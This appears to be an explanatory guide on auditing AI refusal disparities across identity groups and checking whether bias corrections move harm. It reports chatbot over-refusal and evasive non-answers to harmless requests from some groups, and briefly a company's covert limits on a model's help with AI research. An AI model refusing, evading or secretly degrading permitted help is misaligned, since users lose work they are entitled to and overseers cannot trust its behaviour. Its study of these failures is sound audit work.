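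In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 (12B), from 2025, to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences from their openings. Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white. Qwen3-VL, the other model in the study, refused nobody. About 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already given it. These evasions were not safety warnings, but they still burden users, who have to ask again.

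Haq and Saldías also found that users who wrote in African-American English without stating their race got very few refusals, and they describe dialect as a way around safety filters. But most of the difference seems to come from whether users gave a biography, and little from dialect. Without a biography, Gemma evaded 116 prompts in African-American English and 95 in standard English. When users stated an identity, it evaded 630 prompts for Black users and an average of 424 for white and Singaporean users. The study also used only one sentence to represent each dialect, so another sentence might have given a different result.

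In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of prompts in African-American English and 39% of those in standard English. These two studies give little reason to think that dialect alone causes many refusals, but neither tested a current model.

The most recent large test, *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), paired 2,700 invented user profiles with questions from national election surveys. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the time when the user was conservative, 16.2% when the user was liberal and 11.9% when the profile was politically neutral. Among racial groups, it refused white users most often, at 22.0%. An auditor who tested only minority groups would have missed both results.

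Abortion was the topic that Haiku refused most. A company may reasonably want its chatbot not to take sides on abortion, so these refusals are not clearly over-refusals. But a policy of neutrality doesn't justify refusing the same question more often when a conservative asks it.

GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the questions, and for every attribute, refusal rates differed between groups by less than five percentage points. But when rates are this low, one group could still be refused several times as often as another.

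Other tests have found smaller effects or none. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on harmful requests from users with one of 18 stated identities. On average, a model's rate of correct refusal for each identity differed from its overall average by less than one percentage point. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity made the differences larger in two of the three, so an auditor shouldn't assume this instruction works. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), users who disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity got a substantive answer to all 50 questions. With so few questions, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 7%.

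### Crossing the two questions

Claude 3's refusals of questions about Judaism from less educated Iranian or Russian users suggest why an auditor should vary the subject and the asker together. Suppose a chatbot gets harmless questions about mourning customs, and refuses them at these rates:

| | Question names no group | About Jewish people | About Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain biography | 2% | 7% | 7% |
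| Jewish user | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Muslim user | 2% | 11% | 3% |

The chatbot seems to treat Jews and Muslims as possibly hostile when they ask about each other's religion. A Muslim nurse who wants to comfort a Jewish family is almost four times as likely to get a refusal as a Jewish nurse with the same request. An auditor who studied only the users or only the subjects would conclude that the chatbot treats Jews and Muslims alike, because the average refusal rate is 5.3% for every kind of user (the rows) and 7% for questions about either religion (the columns).

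The auditor could run the test like this:

1. Write harmless requests that make sense for every group on the list, and have members of those groups check them. Write a separate set of hateful requests with the same groups swapped in. Keep the two sets apart in the results.
2. Write several plain biographies, and make versions of each that add one identity. Include majority identities, such as white and Christian. Also run every request with no biography, to measure the effect of having one.
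3. Add versions in which the identity is only implied, for instance by a mention of a mosque or by messages that speakers of a dialect wrote themselves. Use several wordings for each.
4. Put the information where the real product would have it. If the chatbot keeps a memory of past conversations, store the biography there, since safety checks may read it too.
5. Combine every kind of request with every kind of user, as in the table above. To detect a difference as large as 3% against 11%, the auditor needs about 160 requests in each cell.
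6. Repeat some requests unchanged, and others with a neutral change of wording, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
7. Record the exact version of the model and the date, and rerun the test when the version changes.

Ten kinds of user and ten kinds of subject make 100 combinations, or 16,000 requests at 160 per combination. An auditor who can't run that many could test each kind of user and each kind of subject with fewer requests, then test the specific combinations where complaints or history suggest a problem.

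### Scoring the answers

An audit that counts only outright refusals would miss much of what these studies found. Khorramrouz and Levy sort answers into compliance, refusal and partial refusal, which they define as doing what the user asked but adding a disclaimer or ethical warning. In one of their examples, a model's answer included a disclaimer that it was not meant to promote bias against Canadians, followed by an argument that Canadians struggle to make tough decisions. The disclaimer did little to protect Canadians, because the user still received the argument.

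For harmless requests, it helps to separate partial answers from complete answers that add a lecture.

| Score | If the request is harmless | If the request is hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | The user gets no help | The model protects the group |
| Partial refusal | Some of the help is missing | The user gets some of the abusive text |
| Lecture | The user gets full help, plus an unrequested warning or a condescending remark | The user gets the abusive text, plus a disclaimer |
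| Full answer | The user gets what they asked for | The user gets the abusive text |

**Evasions.** A chatbot may ask for information it already has, or give an overview that never answers the question. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed no gap of five points or more in its refusals, but it often discussed an issue without giving the rating they had asked for. Even after repeated attempts, they got no usable rating from 47% of prompts with conservative profiles and 37% of those with liberal ones. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed that ten-point gap. The auditor can score an evasion as a full or partial refusal, depending on how much help the user got, but should record it separately.

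**Clarifying questions.** In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental health support said refusals felt especially invalidating when the chatbot mistook them for someone risky or malicious. ChatGPT had begun to redirect one participant's conversations about religious practices, and the participant wanted it to ask what people mean before refusing. When a chatbot asks a clarifying question, an auditor should therefore answer it and score the reply that follows. If the chatbot asks one group such questions much more often than others, the auditor should report that as a burden on the group, even if the chatbot eventually helps everyone.

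**Unneeded mentions of identity.** The users who disclosed an LGBTQIA+ identity got no refusals, but 39 of the 50 answers they received mentioned it, compared with 2 of 50 for users who said they were straight. Such mentions may be welcome in an answer about coming out but irritating in one about insomnia. Reviewers who belong to the group are best placed to judge which mentions helped.

**Garbled answers.** *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that a poor answer in an African language can look like a refusal. If the request was hateful, the model then gets credit for protecting people when it only failed to write coherent text. Someone who reads the language should score the answer's quality separately.

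Two of the six models in *VISTA* returned empty answers about 8% of the time, and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" won't find those refusals. It would also have missed many of Qwen2-VL's other refusals, because only about a quarter of that model's refusals were explicit, and more than half were disclaimers about not judging people by appearance.

An empty answer may also come from a separate safety filter. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them and Claude Fable 5 refused three, each time with an empty reply and a signal that the system had stopped. The other 18 models refused none. Auditors should record these signals because they can help show whether the chatbot or a separate filter refused.

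### What an overall rate can hide

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. A single over-refusal rate in the card isn't enough to answer either of this audit's questions, because even a high refusal rate for a small group barely changes the average.

The choice of test can hide refusals as much as an average does. Fable 5 refused 0.5% of conversations on *HealthBench-Psych*, but *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusal rates from 8.0% to 99.4% on five of eight biomedical benchmarks. On *HealthBench-Psych*, Opus 5 refused ten times, mostly when users asked about psychiatric medication or wrote as clinicians about a patient's care. These users were the most likely to get no answer, yet fairness tests seldom group users by occupation.

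A developer could fix this without revealing how its safeguards work. It could publish the number of harmless prompts about each group and the share refused, and the same figures for each kind of user, with a plain biography as the baseline. It could also publish the refusal rate for hateful requests about each group, so that readers can tell whether a low rate of over-refusal came from weaker protection.

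## Checking whether a bias correction moved the harm

Developers usually test a bias correction on the group it was meant to help. The correction can pass that test and still harm another group, or help some members of the intended group while harming others. The best-studied example is a set of US employment laws.

### "Ban the box"

Many US job application forms have a box for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws make employers remove it and wait until later in hiring to ask about convictions. Supporters wanted to help people with criminal records, and many also expected the laws to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

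Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. Each pair of applicants had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, had a minor felony conviction. An earlier version of the paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gives the callback rates at employers that had the box and then removed it:

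| | Before: no record | Before: record | Before: all | After: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 13.8% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Black applicants | 12.7% | 8.4% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

When these employers could see who had a criminal record, they called back Black and white applicants at almost the same rate. Once they couldn't, the gap in callback rates grew to four percentage points. The gap narrowed slightly over the same period at employers the laws didn't affect, so a general change in hiring doesn't explain the result. After adjusting for the change at those employers, Agan and Starr estimate that white applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterward.

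The evidence is good but not overwhelming. In the 2016 version, most estimates of the change had p-values around 0.04. They also depend on the assumption that, without the laws, the racial gap would have followed the same trend at both kinds of employer. Agan and Starr found this assumption plausible but had too little earlier data to check it.

### Guessing what the form no longer shows

Economists call the likely mechanism statistical discrimination: employers who lack information about a person rely on a generalization about the person's group. Suppose an employer wants to avoid applicants with records but can't see who they are. Its callback rate for a group should then be:

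callback rate = (1 − *q*) × rate for people without a record + *q* × rate for people with one

Here *q* is the share of the group that the employer assumes has a record. For Black applicants, the 11.0% rate implies a *q* of about 40%. For white applicants, the 15.0% rate is higher than even the old rate for white applicants without a record, so employers acted as though no white applicant had one.

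Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black people in the United States have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. By that standard, 40% is too high. The calculation is rough, because it ignores seasonal changes in hiring and because young male applicants may differ from the whole population. But it fits Agan and Starr's conclusion that employers overestimated the racial difference.

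In the same figures, the callback rate for Black applicants rose from 8.4% to 11.0% for those with a record and fell from 12.7% to 11.0% for those without one. White applicants with a record gained most, from 8.8% to 15.0%. The overall rate for Black applicants rose slightly, but only because half of the fictitious applicants had a record. If the share had been a quarter, the rate would have fallen from 11.6% to 11.0%. An auditor who tests a correction on an unrealistic mix of people can therefore get the direction of its effect wrong.

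### The dispute over jobs

Fictitious applicants can't take a job, so the experiment measured only callbacks. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) measured employment instead. It used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times between 2004 and 2014. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws appeared to reduce the share with a job by 3.4 percentage points. For similar Hispanic men, the estimated drop was 2.3 points, with weaker statistical support.

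Older Black men without a degree became more likely to have a job. That makes sense if employers were using age as well as race to guess who had recently been in prison. An audit by race alone would have averaged the younger men's losses with the older men's gains.

Burton and Wasser cast doubt on these estimates in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a 2025 US Census Bureau working paper. After they corrected errors in the list of laws, the result barely changed in the Current Population Survey, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no significant effect. They found no evidence that differences in who took part or how the surveys weighted people explained the disagreement.

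Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the period to 2019. They also found a fall of three to four points in young Black men's employment up to 2014, but a rise of about two points after that, and no significant effect overall. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and Kaestner and Wang find it implausible that such narrow laws had so large an effect. The laws covered few private employers before 2014, and many may have ignored them. In one Minneapolis–St. Paul area survey, 21% of businesses still asked about criminal history on their forms in 2016.

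So the evidence is fairly strong that some employers discriminated more once the criminal-record box came off their applications, but not that the laws reduced Black men's employment nationally. These findings are compatible because a few large chains can change whom they call back without much effect on a whole region's employment. The laws may also work better in government hiring. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes research by the economist Terry-Ann Craigie, who found that bans in public employment helped people with criminal records, with no evidence that the bans encouraged racial stereotyping.

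The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group that supports these laws, objected that the two original studies blamed the reform instead of the root of the problem. It has a point about blame, since it is illegal for employers to use race as a stand-in for a criminal record. But whoever designs a correction has to predict how people will respond to it. Hiding a fact is riskier when decision-makers still want to know it and can see something that correlates with it.

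### Levelling down

Ban the box seems to have moved some harm from one set of applicants to another. A correction can also achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone, which philosophers call levelling down.

Take the message filter from the section on measuring the gap, which wrongly blocks 3% of one group's harmless messages and 1% of everyone else's. Two engineers propose corrections:

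| | The group's rate | Everyone else's rate | Rate ratio | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 3% | 1% | 3 | 10,400 |
| Correction A | 3% | 3% | 1 | 30,000 |
| Correction B | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5 | 10,100 |

Correction A achieves perfect parity by blocking 19,600 more harmless messages, and it doesn't release any from the group it was supposed to help. Correction B halves the number of harmless messages that group loses, without blocking more from anyone else. An engineer who had to minimize the rate ratio would still choose A, because only A brings the rates to parity.

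Nobody would propose A so openly, but an algorithm told to equalize two rates may find that the cheapest way is to do worse on the group it handles well. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that this is common in research on fair machine learning, and that researchers don't measure or report enough to justify it. A paper that reports only a smaller gap doesn't reveal whether anyone benefited. They propose "levelling up" through minimum standards for every group. Instead of requiring the difference between two groups' false positive rates to be small, a developer would require:

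false positive rate of *g* ≤ *m*, for every group *g*

If *m* is 1.5%, Correction B passes and Correction A fails. The developer also needs a limit on missed abuse, because a filter that blocks nothing would meet this standard.

Some philosophers reply that equality can justify some loss. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, considers the objection that an egalitarian must see something good in blinding everyone so that the blind are no worse off than others. Temkin accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect, because it is unfair for only some people to be blind, but denies that it would be better overall, because other values can outweigh equality. In Temkin's view, the objection gets much of its force from the idea that nothing can be bad in any respect unless it is bad for somebody. He rejects that idea, partly because most people think it is bad in one respect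 for vicious people to prosper, even if nobody else suffers.

Another defense is that an organization has a duty to treat people equally, whether or not this produces a better outcome. A city that opened its swimming pool only to white residents could not justify this by saying that closing the pool would leave Black residents no better off. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, observes that most research on fair machine learning assumes that equality is about how goods and opportunities are distributed. Equality can also concern whether people relate to one another as equals, and excluding Black residents from the pool insults them as well as denying them its use.

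These replies justify accepting some loss to achieve parity, but they don't make Correction A a good choice when Correction B is available. They also matter less for scarce goods. If an employer has ten interviews to offer and gives one fewer to men and one more to women, the women gain what the men lose, so this isn't levelling down. It may still be unfair to the men, but that is a separate question.

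### Detoxifying older language models

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* was an early study showing that language models made less toxic had trouble with African-American English and mentions of minorities. These models passed the toxicity test their developers cared about. The researchers found the damage only because they also used automatic scores and human judges to measure how well the models continued text in different dialects and about different groups.

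A speaker of the dialect then gets clumsier answers from a model that its developers describe as safer. The models date from 2021 or earlier, and developers now use different training methods, so we can infer little about current chatbots from the size of the effect.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to draw people, about three weeks after launching it. Users had posted historically inaccurate images, including people of color in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a company blog post.

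Image generators had often drawn only one kind of person, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want variety. But according to Raghavan, Google failed to account for requests that clearly should not produce a range, such as those for a specific kind of person or a particular historical setting. He also said the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

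Google's account describes two mistakes, which need different tests. Testing whether "a doctor" produces a mixture of people would only have shown that the correction worked. To find the first mistake, a tester would have had to request people whose appearance the request already determined. Finding the second would have required comparing refusals for requests such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" and "a Black veterinarian with a dog". Google began restoring the feature in August 2024 with a newer image model.

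### Hiring models that favor women

Researchers have run something like Agan and Starr's experiment on language models, by giving them matching résumés with different names. An, Huang and colleagues did this with one of OpenAI's GPT models for *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). After they adjusted for differences in the résumés, the model's average scores were:

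| Compared with white men | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

Women scored about 0.45 points higher than men. Black candidates scored only 0.07 points lower than white ones, because Black women's high scores almost canceled out Black men's low ones. If an auditor had put everyone who was female or Black into one "minority" group, that group would have scored 0.10 points higher than white men. This pattern is a real, milder version of the classifier that was fair to each race and each sex but not to Black women, except that here the averages hide the low scores of Black men.

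These differences are fractions of a point, so they would mostly affect candidates near a cutoff. Karvonen and Marks found larger differences in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They tested models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An instruction not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests, but when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Wherever a difference appeared, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

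Removing names might not solve this, because the models could also infer race from details such as a candidate's college. Ban the box has the same weakness. Karvonen and Marks instead found the patterns inside each model that represented race and gender and neutralized them, which worked more reliably than instructions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models by comparing how often they said yes to male and female candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, from the oldest generation tested, was the only one that significantly favored men and the only one that favored white candidates. Ten of the other 12 significantly favored women. The largest gap was 5.8 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku (2024), and the next largest was 2.1 points, for DeepSeek-V3.1. Two newer models were close to even. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, and Gemma-4-31B said yes to women 0.18 points more often, or fewer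 than two extra yeses per thousand applications.

Results can also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reviews earlier research and finds that higher scores for women are widespread, but it describes one exception. Job ads in male-dominated fields emphasized leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT reproduced that gendered pattern when it judged candidates. An auditor who used one neutral job description would have missed this pattern.

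### Over-correction or remaining bias

Developers may have trained their models not to favor white men and gone too far, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. The oldest model favored white and male candidates, while later ones mostly did the opposite. Models that favored women more also tended to favor Black candidates more. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that a common training process may have shifted both preferences.

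But these models also differ in data, size and design, so comparing them can't show which change was responsible. Over-correction alone also doesn't explain why the GPT model in An and colleagues' study gave Black men lower scores than white men, since a general push toward minorities should have helped Black men too.

Alternatively, the old bias may remain but show up differently. A model that predicts weaker résumés from a group may rate an ordinary one more highly when it comes from a member of that group, because it exceeds the prediction. Or the model may have learned to favor women when it detects that gender is an issue, while still relying on stereotypes when it doesn't.

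*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) shows one way to tell such explanations apart, using copies of each résumé without a name as a baseline. One ChatGPT model rated an underqualified candidate's résumé higher with a Black name than with no name, but didn't do the same for white or Hispanic names. This could be a sign of lower expectations, though a single résumé is weak evidence. A Gemini model rated the same résumé lower whenever it had a name, whether Black, Hispanic or white. An auditor who compared only the three groups could have mistaken these penalties for equal treatment.

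The most direct test would give strong, average and weak résumés, with and without names, to the same model before and after its fairness training. If only the trained version favors women, the training probably caused the preference, but if both versions do, it came from somewhere else.

### When ignoring race makes things worse

Some corrections teach a model to treat every group identically. That is sensible for résumés, but the right answer to some questions depends on race, sex or religion. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not to women. A model that avoids all distinctions will get such questions wrong. Wang's team tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods for reducing bias could make models worse at recognizing when a difference matters.

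In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Lihao Sun and colleagues found that models with safety training gave unbiased answers to direct questions about race but made more stereotyped word associations than models without it. When "black" and "white" could refer to either race or color, the safety-trained models were less likely to represent the words internally as racial. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't represent race may never activate what it learned about avoiding racial bias. Making the models more likely to represent race reduced the stereotyping.

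Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by strengthening that information. The results don't necessarily conflict. A hiring tool has no legitimate use for a candidate's race, but a moderation model may need to detect that a post is about race to identify what makes it abusive. Removing information about race, as Karvonen and Marks did, could make a moderation model miss more abuse.

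### A before-and-after test

Suppose a forum's filter wrongly blocks too many posts by gay users, and its developers retrain it. An auditor could check the correction like this:

1. Save a working copy of the old filter, and choose the groups and test posts before seeing the new one. Include groups the correction wasn't about, combinations of groups, and users whose identity is unknown.
2. Run both versions on the same posts, including some that mention no group.
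3. For every group, report the rates of wrongly blocked posts and missed abuse before and after, as well as the gaps between groups. If a gap shrank but no group's rates improved, the correction levelled down.
4. If the correction hides information, list what else could reveal it, such as a college, a neighborhood or a style of writing. Vary those clues and see whether the decisions change.
5. Add cases in which the system should treat groups differently, such as a request for a historically accurate picture or a question about a law that applies to only one sex.
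6. Release the new version to a random half of the forum first. The other half then shows what would have happened anyway, as the unaffected employers did for Agan and Starr.

The results might look like this:

| | Harmless posts blocked, before | After | Abuse of the group missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay users | 6% | 2% | 20% | 21% |
| Transgender users | 5% | 8% | 25% | 24% |
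| Muslim users | 3% | 3% | 20% | 35% |
| Straight, non-Muslim men | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |

The correction did what its developers wanted for gay users, but it also blocked more of transgender users' harmless posts and let through far more abuse of Muslims. The developers would have missed both problems if they had checked only the results for gay users, and they would have missed the increase in abuse if they had measured only false positives.

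Running the same posts through the old and new filters makes such changes easier to detect, just as matched pairs do. Suppose that, among 1,000 harmless posts by transgender users, the new filter blocks 38 that the old one allowed and allows 8 that the old one blocked. If the posts come from different authors, a split that uneven would happen by chance in fewer than one audit in 10,000.

The auditor should repeat the test with new posts a few months after the release, because moderators may start to compensate for a filter they think has become too lenient, and users may change how they write to get past it. Similarly, some employers seem to have turned to race only after they could no longer ask about criminal records on job applications.

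## Repairing a filter without letting harm through

Switching off a filter that wrongly blocks a group would usually let through some real abuse as well. An auditor can instead recommend the repairs below, which are listed roughly from least to most work. Each can change how much harm gets through, and none helps everybody.

### Edit the list or move the threshold

Before deleting an entry from a blocklist, the developer should find the posts that only that entry blocks, because the others will stay blocked anyway. Suppose the entry "gay" blocks 1,000 posts, and 700 of them also contain another listed word. Deleting "gay" releases the other 300. If reviewers judge 280 of those harmless and 20 abusive, the deletion would restore 280 harmless posts and let 20 abusive ones through.

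Narrowing an entry in the word list is more cautious. Matching only whole words lets "Scunthorpe" through, and an exception can allow "breast cancer". But exceptions help only people whose phrases the developer thought of. If a sex educator's posts contain six listed words, they will still be blocked after one entry is repaired.

Moving the threshold is just as quick. In the Twitch audit, AutoMod's middle setting let through more of the supportive sentences than the strictest setting did and caught almost as much veiled hate. That makes the middle setting a good choice for those messages, though it might also miss more of the open abuse.

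A single threshold often doesn't close the gap between groups, so a developer may want a higher one for posts that mention a particular group. Suppose the word "Muslim" adds 0.1 to the score of every post, friendly or hateful. Raising the threshold by 0.1 for posts containing the word cancels the bias exactly. But if the word raises only the scores of friendly posts, the same change will let through some hateful posts that the filter had scored correctly, and Muslims will get less protection than everyone else.

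### Add harmless training examples

Retraining takes longer, but it can make a classifier better at telling abuse from ordinary speech, reducing one kind of error without increasing the other. Dixon and colleagues did this by adding harmless text that contained identity words to the training data.

A developer can add too many harmless examples. In the earlier illustration, about 2,600 extra harmless comments made abuse equally common in comments with and without the word "gay". If the developer added 10,000 instead, only 3% of the comments containing the word would be abusive, compared with about 10% of the others. The model could then learn that "gay" is a sign of a harmless comment and miss abuse of gay people. After retraining, the developer should test the filter on hateful sentences about the group as well as friendly ones.

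The source of the examples matters too, because encyclopedia articles about gay history won't teach a model to recognize affectionate teasing. Re-weighting the existing data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, avoids having to collect more, but it can't add kinds of examples that the data lacks.

### Train against an auditor

Retraining a filter to help one group can harm another. Kearns and colleagues designed a training method that checks for this harm in every round of a game between two programs. The Learner chooses a classifier, and the Auditor searches for the subgroup that the classifier treats most unequally.

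The Learner wants to make as few errors as possible while keeping every subgroup g within the limit described earlier, α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ (the group's size times its gap in false positive rates, up to a tolerance). In simplified form, the Learner tries to minimize this total, and the Auditor tries to maximize it:

error + penalty × (α(g) × β(g) − γ)

The Auditor picks the subgroup and the penalty, up to a fixed maximum. If every subgroup is within the tolerance, the Auditor's best penalty is zero. If older speakers of a dialect exceed it, the Auditor selects them and increases the Learner's penalty for wrongly blocking their posts in later rounds. The Learner retrains with the new penalties, and the Auditor searches again.

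The final product is a mixture of classifiers. Suppose the Learner has two equally accurate filters. One wrongly blocks 6% of gay users' harmless posts and 2% of Muslim users', and the other does the reverse. Whichever filter the Learner picks, the Auditor can object to the 6% rate for one group. If the Learner uses each filter for a random half of the posts, it wrongly blocks 4% of each group's harmless posts.

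The mixture is fairer than either filter, but it redistributes wrongful blocks without reducing them. It might also block a post on Monday and allow the same post on Tuesday, which would be hard to explain to the author.

Kearns and colleagues give two versions of the method:

- In one, the Learner uses a strategy called Follow the Perturbed Leader. It picks the classifier that would have done best against the Auditor's past choices, with some random noise added. The Auditor then responds to the Learner's current strategy. This version provably comes close to the best fair mixture in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.
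- In the other, called Fictitious Play, both players respond to the average of their opponent's past moves. Each step is simpler and faster, but the proof guarantees only that the game converges eventually.

An earlier method by other researchers adjusted a separate weight for every subgroup, which is impractical when there are hundreds of thousands. In this game, each player instead solves one learning problem per round. Kearns and colleagues tested Fictitious Play on the crime data mentioned earlier. It made false positive rates roughly equal across every group that a weighted sum of the protected attributes could define, and the classifiers were still accurate enough to be useful.

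The guarantees assume that both players can solve their learning problems perfectly. No efficient method is guaranteed to do this, so real versions use shortcuts such as linear regression, and the Auditor can miss the same kinds of subgroups as the search described earlier. The guarantees extend to new data only if the training set is large and the rules that define the groups are relatively simple.

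If a developer equalizes only false positives, the Learner can still miss much more abuse of one group than of another, because it counts missed abuse only in its total error. Kearns and colleagues note that false negatives can be treated the same way, so the developer could add a limit on those too. The gap β also counts in both directions, so the Learner may sometimes close it by blocking more harmless posts from a group that previously had relatively few blocked.

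### Add a second check

A fast filter can screen every message and pass the ones it would block to a slower, more careful model or a person. Suppose the filter from the section on measuring the gap gets a second check, which clears 90% of the wrongly blocked messages from most users but only half of those from one group.

| | Harmless messages | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after | Rate before | Rate after |
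|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 20,000 | 600 | 300 | 3% | 1.5% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 9,800 | 980 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,400 | 1,280 | 1.04% | 0.13% |

The second check cuts total false positives by 88%, but the rate ratio rises from 3 to 15. The change is still useful, because the group loses half as many messages as before and the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.4. Scrapping the check to bring the ratio back to 3 would be levelling down.

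But a developer who targets only the total has little reason to go further. If the second check worked equally well for the group, the total would fall by 90% instead of 88%. That difference is easy to ignore, but it amounts to 240 of the group's remaining 300 wrongful blocks.

The second check may do worse for the group because it learned from similar data and misclassifies the same dialect. The developer can test for this with a small sample. About 17 wrongly blocked messages from each side would usually be enough to detect a difference between 90% and 50%, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The formula is rough for such small samples, so 30 from each side would be safer. If the check does do worse for the group, the developer could send the group's disputed messages to reviewers who know the dialect.

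A second check that can only release messages can't catch abuse that the first filter missed, and it will release some that the first filter caught. If the first filter correctly blocks 10,400 abusive messages and the second check wrongly releases 2% of them, 208 more abusive messages get through, but so do 9,120 harmless ones that the filter had blocked. For a forum, the benefit probably outweighs the harm.

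### Send the request to a weaker model

A chatbot company can send requests that its filter catches to a less capable model instead of refusing them. That model can answer most ordinary questions but gives a malicious user less help. Anthropic did this with biology questions on Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that caught almost every question about biology. According to Silicon Canals, basic questions about how cancer works set them off, and so did questions about prions or mRNA vaccines. One researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that simply typing "Hello" into a new session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was enough to trigger the classifier. The researcher's project files may have triggered the block, since Anthropic's safety checks on some other models also read files and stored memory, but this is a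 guess.

Anthropic says that, to narrow the filter, it spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, wrote new training data based on the rules, and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it announced that, in testing, biology "fallbacks", its term for switches to the weaker model, had fallen by about 85% across its products.

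The change mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, but it also helped clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence about professional biologists. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that 9,000 of every 10,000 fallbacks at launch came from such requests and 1,000 from professional research. Anthropic could have removed 8,500 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the professional ones. Total fallbacks would fall by 85%, but the professionals' fallback rate would rise eighteenfold relative to everyone else's.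 The second-check example shows the same pattern with a different small group.

The August announcement doesn't include a miss rate either. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use means useful for both good and harm). A diagram in the announcement shows the old classifier blocking a wide "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, and the new one blocking a narrower margin. If the diagram is accurate, the change let through little extra harm, but readers can't check this without a miss rate.

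Sending a request to a weaker model excludes people less than refusing it, but they still get worse help. Comparing Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, roughly shows how much worse. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the model scored 55.8% with Fable's safeguards and 60.9% with Mythos's looser ones. Fable's score averages tasks the safeguards didn't affect with tasks that went to a weaker model, so a toxicologist whose every request goes to the weaker model loses much more than the difference between the two scores.

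Users should also know when they have been switched. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research at its June launch, then dropped the policy after protests. The company had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, up to 30% of their requests would have been affected. They probably sent more, which would lower that share, but the overall figure still understates the burden on them.

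In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert still objected to the visible limits that replaced the hidden ones, but could test for them and found them easy enough to understand and live with. A user who doesn't know about a switch may blame the question for a worse answer, or trust that answer.

### When a miss could be catastrophic

In 2025 Anthropic said it wanted its filters to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. It later chose a much broader filter for Fable 5 because the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that the model could give an attacker help that was unavailable anywhere else.

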